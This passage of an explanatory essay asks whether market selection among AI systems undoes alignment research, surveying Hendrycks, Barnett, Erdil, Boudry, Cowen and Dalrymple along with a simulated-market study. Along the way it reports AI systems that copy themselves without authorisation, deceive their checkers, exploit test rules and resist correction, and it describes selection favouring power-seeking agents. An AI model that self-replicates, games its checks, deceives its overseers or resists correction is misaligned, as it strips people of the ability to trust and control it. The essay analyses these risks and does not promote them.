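# Does AI safety research still matter if markets, not developers, decide which AI systems spread?

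## The argument, step by step

AI safety research aims to make AI systems aligned, check that they are, and keep them that way. A system is aligned when it reliably does what the people it serves intend. The field includes training methods that discourage a model from lying, tests that look for dangerous behaviour before release, and tools for reading a model's internal activity. Much of the work happens at or near the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This research makes the most sense if the way those companies build their systems has a lasting effect on how AI behaves.

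According to one objection, AI safety research no longer matters if markets decide which AI systems spread. AI systems are products, and those that earn more get more copies, computing power and successors, while the rest fall out of use. This process is called economic selection here. On this view, it will eventually spread whichever systems produce the most, whatever values their developers gave them, and undo the work that went into those values.

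The idea has a long history. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would eventually rule the world. He supposed they would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Economists have also long described markets in evolutionary terms, since a profitable firm can outlast an unprofitable one without understanding why it is profitable. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applied this reasoning to modern AI, and much of the current debate is a response to that paper.

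### The premises

Written out, the argument against safety research has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Many variants of AI systems, differing in behaviour, compete for customers, investment and computing power.
2. The variants that produce the most spread, and the others dwindle.
3. Competition therefore weeds out values that cost output. Values that cost nothing drift, rising or falling by chance.
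4. Safety research changes what some developers build, but it does not change what the market selects.
5. So safety research does not affect which values prevail.

The conclusion needs two further assumptions that usually go unstated. The first is that competition continues. If the values of the most powerful agents stopped changing, a state known as lock-in, those values would persist, and it would matter a great deal how the agents came to hold them. The second is that research cannot change how much holding a value hurts an agent's ability to compete. A researcher who finds a way to make a model honest with less harm to its competitiveness may well change which models win, even though customers still pay for the same things.

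Few people defend the whole argument. Hendrycks expects developers who build altruistic AIs to lose out to others who don't, but still recommends work on AI motives, constraints and institutions. Matthew Barnett, who expects consumers and regulators to shape AI values more than developers do, assumes that somebody solves the technical problem of alignment. Ege Erdil, a founder of the automation company Mechanize, comes closer to defending all of it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that the values of the far future will depend on which values are functional and competitive then, and much less on what individuals do long before. But when Patel pressed him about a future full of suffering digital workers, Erdil said that one could try to align present systems to care about happiness. He advised discounting the distant future because people can't predict their effect on it,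 which is a weaker claim than that they have no effect.

Four views differ on which premises to accept. People who think markets will override developers' values largely accept the first four. People who expect markets to favour well-behaved AI reject premise 3's assumption that alignment reduces output. They argue that customers want systems that do as they are told, so good behaviour helps a system sell. People who think alignment lasts only while it is visible and rewarded dispute premise 4, because what buyers reward depends on what they can see, and research can change what they see. Others think good values can compete on equal terms, because an agent with any values can copy a rival's way of gaining resources and use the gains for its own values later, an idea called strategy-stealing. They conclude that premise 3 fails for any sufficiently patient agent.

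Researchers also disagree about who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, grant that market competition meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. But people decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release, and can foresee some of the consequences, so Boudry and Friederich compare the process to breeding domestic animals, in which breeders can select for docility. They concede that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks fears. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, which answers a later commentary by Boudry, doubt that breeding is so safe, because a breeder of complex AI can test only its behaviour, and such tests tend to miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that usefulness trades off against controllability, which is premise 3 in biological terms.

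### How an AI system reproduces

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Ordinary commerce is enough to meet all three, even if no AI system wants offspring.

The simplest route is deployment, because a provider runs more copies of a model when customers use it more. If the model is open-weight, with its parameters published, anyone can copy and alter it. A developer also builds its next model partly from the last one, reusing code, data and training recipes, and sometimes training the new model on the old one's outputs. Competitors imitate models that sell well. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures and datasets that worked before. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*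 (2026) describes how models with high test scores attract more usage and funding, and so gain more descendants. A system, its copies and the successors built from it form a lineage.

AI inheritance differs from biological inheritance in ways that have opposing effects on evolution. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, AI can pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations, which would speed up evolution. Boudry and Friederich stress that companies borrow freely from one another. As improvements spread across lineages, the lineages become less separate, and selection among them weakens somewhat.

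Self-copying would be another route, and it is no longer entirely speculative. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans control reproduction, from open "ecosystem" settings, where they don't. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but object that no one has said how to measure when a system has crossed from one to the other. The economic argument does not depend on whether a system has crossed, because it also holds in a breeder setting as long as the breeders are seeking revenue.

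Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how selection works in two small markets in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run started with twenty agents, all based on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before any question. Every round, the agents faced the same five-digit arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but each token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote cost one unit. New agents, with reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts, replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents never learned the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been strategising.

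After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37 percent to 94 percent in the market that fined mistakes and fallen from 37 percent to 10 percent in the market that charged by the token. The token charge created the pressure behind this fall. The founding agents wrote about 310 tokens per answer and lost about 210 units a round, which would have used up their starting balance of 1,000 in five rounds. In eight of the ten runs of this market, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

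So far this fits the first two premises, but it fits the third less well. The token market neither rewarded accuracy nor penalized mistakes, so accuracy should have drifted. Instead it collapsed, because an agent that writes less also works less out; across all the agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version with no selection, removing two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent in that version, a change they could not distinguish statistically from chance, and the twenty founding lines still shrank to about seven. So drift does happen, but a value drifts freely only if it has no connection to anything the market prices, and nobody has a list of those values. The experiment is also a toy, with rules chosen to produce a clear effect, and it evolved prompts instead of trained models.

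### Three things selection might reward

The two markets had the same agents but produced opposite populations. A system's selection criterion is what it must score well on to spread. Three such criteria tend to be conflated in the argument: total output, the owner's profit, and the number of copies of the system.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which the three can diverge. Firms own machines, and the software in each machine determines how much of its output becomes new machines and how much becomes goods for people. Suppose, for illustration, that two machines each make ten units a year. The first puts one unit into new machines and nine into consumer goods, while the second puts three into new machines and seven into goods. Consumers are better off with the first, but the second multiplies three times as fast. If a new machine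 of either kind sells for the same price as a unit of goods, the owner earns the same from both and has no reason to prefer one. The owner earns more from the first only if buyers can tell the two kinds apart and pay less for new machines of the second kind. Ely and Szentes prove that market prices keep the self-promoting kind in check when transparency, the ability of buyers and overseers to tell how a system will behave, is perfect, but not when it is imperfect.

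For present-day products, the gap between output and profit is probably the more pressing one. A chatbot that flatters its users may keep subscribers while making their work worse. A system that saves its owner money by shifting costs onto strangers adds to profit and may reduce output. Selection for a system's own copies would favour different behaviour, such as steering users towards products built on the same model. Premise 2 is about systems that "produce the most", but the mechanism behind it is revenue, and the frightening conclusions, such as Hendrycks's expectation of deceptive and power-seeking agents, come from reasoning about copies. Evidence of selection for output, profit or copies is not by itself evidence of selection for either of the others.

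### Doing what users intend, and having good values

An aligned system carries out someone's intentions, which can be bad. A system that reliably helps a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about domestication. If an army breeds AI systems for lethality, the systems are dangerous even though humans remain in full control of the breeding.

Serving people's intentions is also different from pleasing them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI should turn out submissive rather than domineering, because it has never had to compete for resources as organisms do and humans select it for usefulness. The paper identifies the danger as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A sycophantic AI confirms people's unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions. If this is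 right, the systems that users select will not reliably be good even for those users.

These distinctions matter because market pressure affects each trait differently. A customer gains directly from a system that does what she asks and will pay for it, but she has less reason to pay for benefits to everyone else. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use "aligned" to mean something closer to public spirit: an AI system gives up part of its resources to provide people with a service such as public health. When all AI lineages benefit equally from a healthier and more capable population, including those that contributed nothing, only the helpful lineage gives up resources, so it falls behind its competitors. Gratitude helps these systems compete only if people direct it at the particular systems that earned it. The argument against safety research is therefore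 much stronger when it is about concern for third parties than when it is about following a paying customer's instructions, and people who state it in terms of "values" rarely say which they mean.

### The arithmetic of a small disadvantage

How fast would selection work? Lo and Zhao's model contains the simplest form of the calculation, once one strips out the shocks and rewards that they add to it. Suppose that each unaligned system gives rise to *m* systems in the next generation and each aligned one to *m*(1 − *c*). Here *c* is the alignment cost, often called the alignment tax: the fraction of its growth that a system gives up by being aligned. Now divide one population by the other. The *m* cancels, so it makes no difference how fast AI is growing overall, and the odds of aligned to unaligned systems shrink by the same factor every generation:

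odds after *t* generations = starting odds × (1 − *c*)^*t*

A population that is 99 percent aligned starts at odds of 99 to 1 and falls to half aligned when the odds are even. If aligned systems have a 20 percent disadvantage, the odds are multiplied by 0.8 each generation. Reaching even odds then takes about 21 generations, because 0.8 to the 21st power is a little under 1/99. Lo and Zhao equate a generation with one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, so 21 generations would take roughly 5 to 21 years.

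| Alignment cost per generation | Aligned share at the start | Generations until half | At three months each | At one year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 21 | 5 years | 21 years |
| 5% | 99% | 90 | 23 years | 90 years |
| 1% | 99% | 458 | 115 years | 458 years |
| −5% (alignment helps) | 1% | 95 | 24 years | 95 years |

The mathematics also allows *c* to be negative, as in the last row, a case missing from the argument. If alignment attracts customers and adds 5 percent to growth, a tiny aligned minority takes over about as quickly as a large aligned majority would collapse if alignment reduced growth by 5 percent. The sign of *c* determines whether the aligned share grows or shrinks, and its size determines how fast. If alignment reduces growth by 20 percent and cycles are short, an overwhelming aligned lead could vanish before a new government policy takes full effect, whereas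 at 1 percent there might be a century or more to respond.

The dates are much less certain than the generation counts. Hendrycks imagines AIs that design their own successors and pass through several generations in minutes. At one generation a minute, 458 generations take less than eight hours. But *c* is a cost per cycle, and there is no reason to expect it to stay the same when the cycle shrinks from a year to a minute. The formula also keeps *c* fixed for centuries, though in that time competitors would presumably copy one another's methods and buyers would change their minds.

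### Four aims of safety research

Safety research can pursue at least four different aims, and each one touches a different part of this calculation.

Safety research can lower the alignment cost, *c*. Halving *c* from 5 percent to 2.5 percent roughly doubles the time to an even split, from 90 generations to 182, and pushing it below zero reverses the process, so that the aligned system gains share. An engineer who makes a careful model as fast and capable as a careless one is lowering *c*, even if no one involved thinks of it as alignment work. Premise 4 doesn't rule this out, because the aligned system can score better on the market's criterion without the criterion changing.

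A second aim of safety research is to make alignment easier to detect. Better tests, audits and tools for inspecting a model's internals may not change the model, but they let buyers pay extra for systems that behave well and let regulators refuse those that don't. Contrary to premise 4, this research does change what the market selects.

Another task for safety research is keeping alignment stable from one generation to the next. The table assumes that the successors of aligned systems are always aligned. If alignment instead carries no competitive disadvantage, but 1 percent of the aligned systems' descendants lose it in each generation and none regain it, a 99 percent share falls to half in about 68 generations. With perfect inheritance and a 1 percent disadvantage, the same fall takes 458 generations. When nearly all systems start out aligned, a small rate of loss therefore reduces the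 aligned share much faster than a small competitive disadvantage does.

Last, research can aim to put one developer's chosen values into that developer's systems. In the formula this raises only the starting share, which matters surprisingly little. At a cost of 5 percent, raising the share from 99 percent to 99.9 percent, a tenfold improvement in the odds, adds 45 generations, about half of what halving the cost would add. The objection is strongest against this aim, but even here it is much weaker if lock-in arrives while the lead still holds, because the leading developer's chosen values would then be among those that stay.

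## The case that markets will override developers' values

In January 2024, Matthew Barnett argued that customers and laws would matter far more than the values of the team that built the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do. Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu the following year, was responding to people who feared that this team might be selfish or unrepresentative of humanity.

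### Customers and laws

According to Barnett, the people he was answering pictured AI development in two stages. In the first, companies sell limited products such as GPT-4 and Gemini, and the market, regulators and, to some degree, developers shape how those products behave. In the second, general AI arrives, and its values come almost entirely from whoever builds it. Barnett proposed dropping the second stage. He expected AI to become more general in small steps, with no single system that could fairly be called the first AGI, so he saw no point at which the ordinary pressures on companies would stop. Companies have to obey the law, and those that won't give customers what they want tend to lose them to competitors that will.

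He also gave reasons to care about developers' motives. Economies of scale may leave only a few firms, a government might take over the industry, and successful developers could become rich enough to hold unusual political power. He thought these points justified some concern, but still considered developers' values a relatively minor factor.

Barnett's argument depends heavily on the assumption that somebody has solved the technical problem of alignment. A customer who wants an AI accountant that never hides a loss can reward honesty only if at least one company knows how to build an honest system. If none does, every product on sale has whatever dispositions training happened to produce, and her choice among them changes little. Market pressure can pass customers' preferences on to AI systems only after safety research has succeeded, at least in part.

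He advised worrying less about the intentions of particular leaders, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, and more about market structures and the institutions that govern AI. Someone who follows this advice is still trying to influence what AI systems value.

The mechanism needs human customers and human lawmakers, so its weak point is how long it can last. In 2023 Barnett himself described how people might lose control. In his scenario, AI takes over nearly all work, and people retire, keeping their titles but handing over the real decisions. The AIs serve willingly at first, but environmental pressure and cultural evolution change their values until they decide to follow other rules. He thought this could happen within years or decades, without any deception, and even if alignment had been nearly perfect at the start. His consumer model therefore describes the period in which people still do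 the buying, and a separate account is needed for what shapes AI values after that.

### What ended slavery

Erdil and Besiroglu made this case in an April 2025 interview with Patel. Erdil claims that future values will depend on what is functional and competitive, and he bases this on a distinction between two kinds of historical outcome. Some, such as a region's language or religion, may go back to accidents a thousand years old, and he calls these legacy effects. Others, such as how cities look, how people spend their days and what they buy, depend, he thinks, on the technology and economy of the time. He puts the end of slavery in this second group.

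Besiroglu borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's question of what somebody in the 1500s, knowing only what people knew then, could have done to improve today's world by their own standards. He thinks people today are in a worse position, because far more will change before technology stops advancing than has changed since 1500. He called trying to find actions with predictably good effects that far ahead "pretty hopeless".

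Patel offered the British abolitionists as a counterexample. They persuaded their compatriots that slavery was wrong, and the British Empire then used its power to suppress it. He thought much of the world could, in principle, still have slaves today. Erdil answered that the Industrial Revolution had made slavery inefficient. Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s, even though Britain could not have forced it to. European states dropped rules that tied people to the land because those rules had begun to hold back the economy. Plantation owners had relied on force because sugar work was so dangerous that few people would have done it for pay, but this kind of work became a smaller part of the economy.

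Rome and the American South do not fit this account well. Patel had interviewed a historian who thought that about a fifth of the people under Roman control were slaves, many of them outside agriculture, and that slavery reached this scale because the Roman economy was mature. Slavery shrank when the economy became less complex, so a more advanced economy does not always have less use for slaves. In the American South, planters were still making good money from slavery in 1860, and it took a war to end it.

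Erdil added that people have always valued freedom and equality, but farming societies suppressed those values because authoritarian rule worked better for them. Industrial wealth then let people act on their preferences. Patel pointed out that this supports the other side, because if growing wealth lets agents act on preferences they already have, it matters a great deal which preferences people put into AI systems before those systems become wealthy. AI systems get their preferences from training, as humans got theirs from evolution. Erdil conceded that aligning AI to bad values could plausibly affect the future, though in what he called more fragile ways, and he doubted that anyone has much leverage over the outcomes people care about most.

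The two men were partly answering different questions. Erdil asks whether slavery would have ended eventually, and he thinks it would not have lasted a thousand years longer even if the Mongols had built a larger empire full of slaves. But Britain passed its abolition act in 1833, and Brazil did not free its last slaves until 1888. Even if economic change made abolition inevitable in both countries, the 55-year gap was longer than most enslaved people lived.

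They also discussed factory farming, which fits Erdil's theory better than slavery does. Patel pointed out that economic incentives had created it, possibly increasing total suffering while people believed their values were improving. Erdil expects it to end when the incentives go away. If he is right, moral persuasion may do little for farm animals, but a cheap substitute for meat could do a lot. So even if values follow incentives, people can still influence values by changing what is profitable, through inventions or laws. Erdil seems to accept this. He suggested building the capacity to intervene later, including by limiting competition if it turned out to cause a great deal of suffering, although he expects that limiting competition now would do harm.

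### Centuries and decades

Erdil's examples play out over centuries, while safety researchers usually hope to affect systems that companies will release in the next few years, and perhaps their successors. Explaining why sugar plantations disappeared gives only weak evidence about whether developers who adopt a method for training honest models now will still use it in ten years. If alignment reduces a system's growth by 1 percent per generation, and generations take months, aligned systems could remain the majority for a century.

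AI could also speed history up. If a decade of AI-driven growth brings as much change as several past centuries, the amount of change matters more than the number of years. Besiroglu made roughly this point when he said that acceleration makes even the next ten years hard to predict. Patel concluded instead that nobody today needs to influence an emperor a thousand years away if the important transition is close enough to influence directly. Erdil agreed that the present offers more leverage than the past, perhaps by orders of magnitude, but thought the absolute amount was still small. He and Besiroglu expect automation to spread through so many organisations that no single laboratory can set its course. Their pessimism therefore depends partly on how concentrated the industry becomes.

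Timing is also disputed. Erdil expected that by about 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker can do, and Besiroglu expected this somewhat earlier. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz could see why people with the founders' beliefs would start Mechanize, but he thought those beliefs were wrong, especially the belief that AGI was relatively far off.

Erdil distrusts long-range plans and gives a good example. Before the Second World War, the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within weeks. Britain had fewer in six years than the government had expected in the first three weeks. He concludes that people should keep their institutions flexible and adapt as they learn. But the officials' mistake was overconfidence about what a new technology would do, and anyone who confidently forecasts that today's alignment work will have no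 lasting effect risks the same mistake.

He thinks better of alignment research than his view of the far future might suggest. He opposes a pause in AI development partly because he thinks alignment researchers need large models to learn from. He said a researcher limited to the computing budgets of 2016 would have discovered none of the things that turned out to be useful. This argument assumes that safety research produces useful results.

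### Is the path of technology fixed?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made a stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written* than any of them had made alone. They argued that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They wrote that AI agents that replace workers entirely will be so useful that somebody will build them, so the only choice is whether to hasten their arrival or wait for others to do it.

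Barnett and colleagues drew much of their evidence from independent invention. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europeans for over 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional soldiers. Inventions also tend to appear soon after they become possible. By the essay's estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Countries have held back nuclear power, but only because coal, oil and gas do a similar job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to control them. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to spread despite such efforts too, because no country could refuse it without falling far behind.

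Even if all of this is true, it would show which machines people will build but little about how those machines will behave. AI could do every job and still obey its owners, flatter them or rob them. The claim that markets override developers' values needs a further assumption, that competition leaves only one workable set of values. The essay's comparison with biology helps show what that would require. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina because there are few good ways to form an image, but there may be many ways to be a profitable assistant.

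In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, also disputes the essay's history. He points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts, though they had roads and could have used wheelbarrows. The Incas used llamas to carry loads but not to pull anything. Societies can evidently leave a useful invention unused for centuries. Drago also complains that the thesis is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people resisted offered no decisive advantage. This seems fair unless the defenders say beforehand which technologies are decisive. They do so for AI, so at least that part of their forecast could turn out wrong.

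Drago's most useful example is renewable energy. For a long time it could not compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors who worried about the climate paid for it until it became competitive on cost. The essay uses energy to show that people can restrain a technology when a good substitute exists, and in this case people made the substitute. An aligned AI system that is just as productive as competitors built with less care would be a similar substitute, and researchers would make one by lowering the alignment cost. The comparison is encouraging, but it also shows how much money and patience may be needed before the market takes over.

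Drago is less convincing when he says that Mechanize contradicts itself by recruiting people to bring about something inevitable. A person can believe that an outcome is certain and still want it sooner, and Mechanize writes that the remaining choice is about speed. Drago's argument that the order of development matters is stronger. Companies have good reason to build tools that help workers while those workers still have money to spend. If full automation comes first, the market for such tools may never develop.

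Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the essay leaves out the possibility that humanity, which coordinates badly now, could get better at it. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people building technology that makes human labour worthless. He also pointed to Barnett's 2023 scenario, in which people might use AI to foresee the drift in AI values and take steps against it, a possibility missing from the later essay. Barnett replied that his views had changed less than Kulveit supposed. He objects to AIs seizing power by force, but thinks a gradual and legal transfer of power to them would probably be good, or at least neutral. The two therefore disagree partly about whether the predicted outcome would be bad, which evidence about markets will not settle.

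One reply, *water above the ocean*, is by a self-described technological determinist. It accepts that how an economy produces things largely determines what its society is like, but rejects the conclusion that choices don't matter. Britain was too small to hold its empire forever, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with millions of people displaced and hundreds of thousands dead. The Amish have resisted modern incentives for generations. China kept silk production from spreading westward for centuries, though anyone who copied it could have profited. Delays that long would matter enormously for AI, as would whether the transition went more like Canada's or India's.

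### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, arguing that competition among companies and armed forces is enough to meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He expects many kinds of AI agent because corporations want profit and armies want defence, and because a varied group of systems tends to make better decisions than a single one. In his view, some agents will spread faster because they are more useful, because they merely seem useful, or because daily operations depend on them so heavily that nobody dares to switch them off.

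The three conditions alone prove very little. Hendrycks lists ten things that meet them, including musical genres, car designs and legal systems. He does not claim that all of them endanger people, since many, such as car designs, are not agents. He writes that once the conditions hold, the open question is how intense selection will be, which depends on how fast AIs adapt, how much they vary and how fiercely their makers compete. The whole argument then depends on the next step, that selection among AI agents will favour selfish ones.

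He defines a selfish system as one that behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone unemployed often qualifies, and so does one that is generous to other AIs but not to people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument more briefly, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent successors that are harder to interpret. This definition is broad enough to include spreadsheet software that replaced clerks. It also makes the claim that selection favours selfishness nearly true by definition, since whatever spreads must have behaved in ways that spread it. The alarming claim is the narrower one that selection will favour AIs that lie, break the law and seek power.

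Hendrycks supports the narrower claim by comparing the options open to two agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that would be profitable and safe, so over many such occasions it should do better. This reasoning holds if the agent judges its risks well and nobody else can see its instructions. It fails when other people respond to the restriction itself. For example, a bank might well pay more for a system that cannot embezzle than for one that has so far chosen not to. Whether unscrupulous agents win therefore depends on how well buyers can tell them from scrupulous ones and how heavily courts and customers punish the ones they catch.

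Boudry and Friederich also challenge the argument by comparing AI development to animal breeding, where people do the selecting. Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He grants that people choose which AIs to keep, but argues that competition largely dictates their choices, so a company that breeds its AI to be competitive is still carrying out natural selection. This is a reasonable description of a company that has no room to put other goals ahead of competitiveness, but it does not establish the disputed claim that selfish systems are more competitive.

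He supports his forecast with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and surpassed Deep Blue within hours, but nobody could inspect its reasoning in the same way. Language models then developed skills their makers had not planned for, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. At each step developers gained performance and lost some ability to see how their systems worked. This is evidence that they will trade transparency for capability when the gain is large. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while a modern chatbot, despite its faults, carries out a far wider range of its users' intentions.

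People and animals are often kind to one another despite natural selection, so Hendrycks has to explain why AIs would not be kind to people. He goes through the main mechanisms used to explain cooperation and finds that each would fail to protect humans or even make things worse.

| Source of cooperation | How it works in people and animals | Why Hendrycks expects it to fail humans |
|---|---|---|
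| Reciprocity, direct or through reputation | Those who help others get help in return | Far more capable AIs would gain little from human help |
| Kin selection | A gene for helping relatives spreads because relatives often carry it | AIs resemble one another much more than they resemble people |
| Group selection | Cooperative groups beat divided ones | Groups made up only of AIs would beat mixed groups |
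| Moral reasoning | Reflection widens the circle of those who deserve concern | Moral truths would have to exist, be good for humans and also motivate AIs |

The row on reciprocity matters most for a market. Hendrycks says reciprocity works as long as humans can benefit AIs, which could be a long time. Erdil expects wages to fall eventually, but expects people to own enormous amounts of capital by then. If people own the data centres and decide which systems run in them, they control what an AI lineage most needs, even if their labour is worthless. AI capability alone would not end this arrangement, which would end only if humans lost their property or effective control over how AIs use it. Hendrycks does expect that control to weaken as companies stop checking decisions that have gone well for years.

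Hendrycks proposes three kinds of remedy. First, developers can give AIs better objectives, for example through a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates from rival moral theories and acts on the bargain they strike. Second, they can add an artificial conscience that blocks immoral actions, or use other networks to inspect a system's internals for hidden plans. The third kind is institutional. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation, and AIs could band together, with human help, to restrain any AI that tries to dominate the rest. Hendrycks finds weaknesses in all of these remedies and expects selection to favor AIs that exploit them, so he recommends using many remedies at once, in the hope that they don't share the same weaknesses.

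"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans," Dan Hendrycks's paper and the best-known evolutionary argument about AI, ends with three recommendations. The first is to support research on AI safety, and the others are to avoid giving AIs rights for several decades and to cooperate internationally to remove competitive pressure. Hendrycks thinks safety techniques can change the make-up of the AI population and help people weed out unsafe agents, so he rejects the premise that research has no effect on selection.

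His paper does count against research on safety methods that only the most conscientious company would use, because he expects altruistic AIs to lose to less altruistic ones. Cheap methods that competitors will copy have better prospects, as do methods that let a regulator catch companies that refuse to adopt safety measures.

### Selection for systems that take sides

Hendrycks fears systems that serve themselves, while the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne find danger in systems that serve somebody. Their paper *AI Survival Stories* considers a simple argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They count near-extinction and the permanent loss of human control as destruction, and they look ahead a few thousand years. Humanity might escape in four ways. AI progress could stall for technical reasons, or people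 could ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that give it no reason to destroy anyone, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason.

The three philosophers cite selection pressure as an objection to relying on AI's goals. Companies want AI workers that pursue long-term aims for the benefit of some people over others. An AI indifferent to humanity would not take sides in this way, so the philosophers expect strong selection pressure to design systems that are not indifferent. They expect such systems to come into serious conflict with people.

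In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc accepts that the pressure exists but thinks the argument is missing a step. Nation-states also plan for the long term, favour their own citizens and come into conflict with other people, but nobody would conclude from this alone that states will destroy humanity. That conclusion would also need an explanation of how they would do it, including the weapons and the people in charge of them. Svarc adds that if economic incentives push developers towards AI that cares about what happens to people, they should push even harder against AI that wants everyone dead.

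Svarc is right about the missing step, but the reversal is less secure because it assumes each buyer would pay to avoid a danger to everybody. A company that chooses a ruthless AI negotiator gets the whole benefit and bears only a tiny share of any added risk to humanity. It may also be unable to tell which products carry the risk. States are only partly reassuring for similar reasons, since several built nuclear weapons even though none wanted a nuclear war.

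In this exchange, the market supplies systems that faithfully serve their owners, and the harm comes from conflicts among those owners. Better methods for making AI follow instructions would not prevent that harm, though laws and treaties might. This differs from the objection to safety research, in which the market undoes alignment.

The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, because the risk depends so much on the period considered. If conflict among such systems carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, the total chance would be about 1 percent over ten years and about 95 percent over 3,000 years.

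## The case that markets will favour well-behaved AI

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he did not see why Hendrycks found his own evolutionary argument so persuasive. He objected that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion by verbal reasoning, although biology and economics have many formal models. Cowen asked for a formal model of the argument and named two things it should contain.

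One reason was that people choose and recommend AIs that please them, and many already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Cowen therefore expected AIs to evolve to please people, at least for a while. Some buyers might want a ruthless assistant, but he doesn't look for ruthlessness in the people he hires.

The other was contracts. An employer can often get good work from someone with different interests by choosing how to pay them. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the employer can charge a fixed fee and let the worker keep whatever the business earns beyond it, which gives the worker every reason to run it well. A worker who dislikes risk needs some insurance, and so will shirk somewhat. Cowen thought the same might hold for AIs, and added that people might stop investing in AIs that shirked altogether. Contracts work only on an AI that wants something its employer can withhold, whereas losing investment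 would end a product line regardless of what the AI wants.

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, ran a British government research programme on safe AI until 2026. He goes further, arguing that misaligned products don't sell and so economic selection now favours alignment, according to the notes to his 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. His example is OpenAI's o3, which he calls a pathological liar. He blames training that rewarded the model whenever an automatic checker accepted its answer, which taught it to fool the checker. He thinks economic pressure corrects such mistakes, presumably because customers tire of a model that lies to them. His estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe fell from over 70 percent in 2022 to under 5 percent, though this also reflects his belief that models trained on human writing have a natural sense of good and evil.

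OpenAI did sell o3, so the claim can only be that such products lose ground over time. Even Dalrymple describes uneven progress. He considers Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction and its later Fable 5 a recovery. His interviewer also pointed out that in business simulations run by Andon Labs, Claude, which many people consider the best-aligned model, played ruthlessly while OpenAI's models played fair. Dalrymple thinks Anthropic had accidentally taught Claude that tests are games in which breaking rules is fine. That may be the cause, but it doesn't explain why a customer who wants profits would object to the behaviour.

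Dalrymple also uses "alignment" in an unusual sense. He opposes training AIs to accept correction from people, and he wants systems wise enough to refuse harmful requests. The market gives companies a much weaker reason to build AI that sometimes refuses customers than to build AI that does what they ask.

### Breeding and running wild

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to animal breeding, using dogs as an example. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or stop it from breeding, so aggressive dogs are less likely to leave descendants. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes his definition of natural selection without saying so. He uses the minimal definition, which covers dog breeding, to argue that AI will evolve, but bases his prediction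 that it will be selfish on what blind selection does in the wild.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" describes how far a process resembles evolution in the wild. Each dimension is a scale, and a population can be high on one and low on another. For example, most computer viruses copy themselves but never mutate, and empires grow at one another's expense without having offspring.

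| Dimension | Strongly Darwinian | AI development, according to Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
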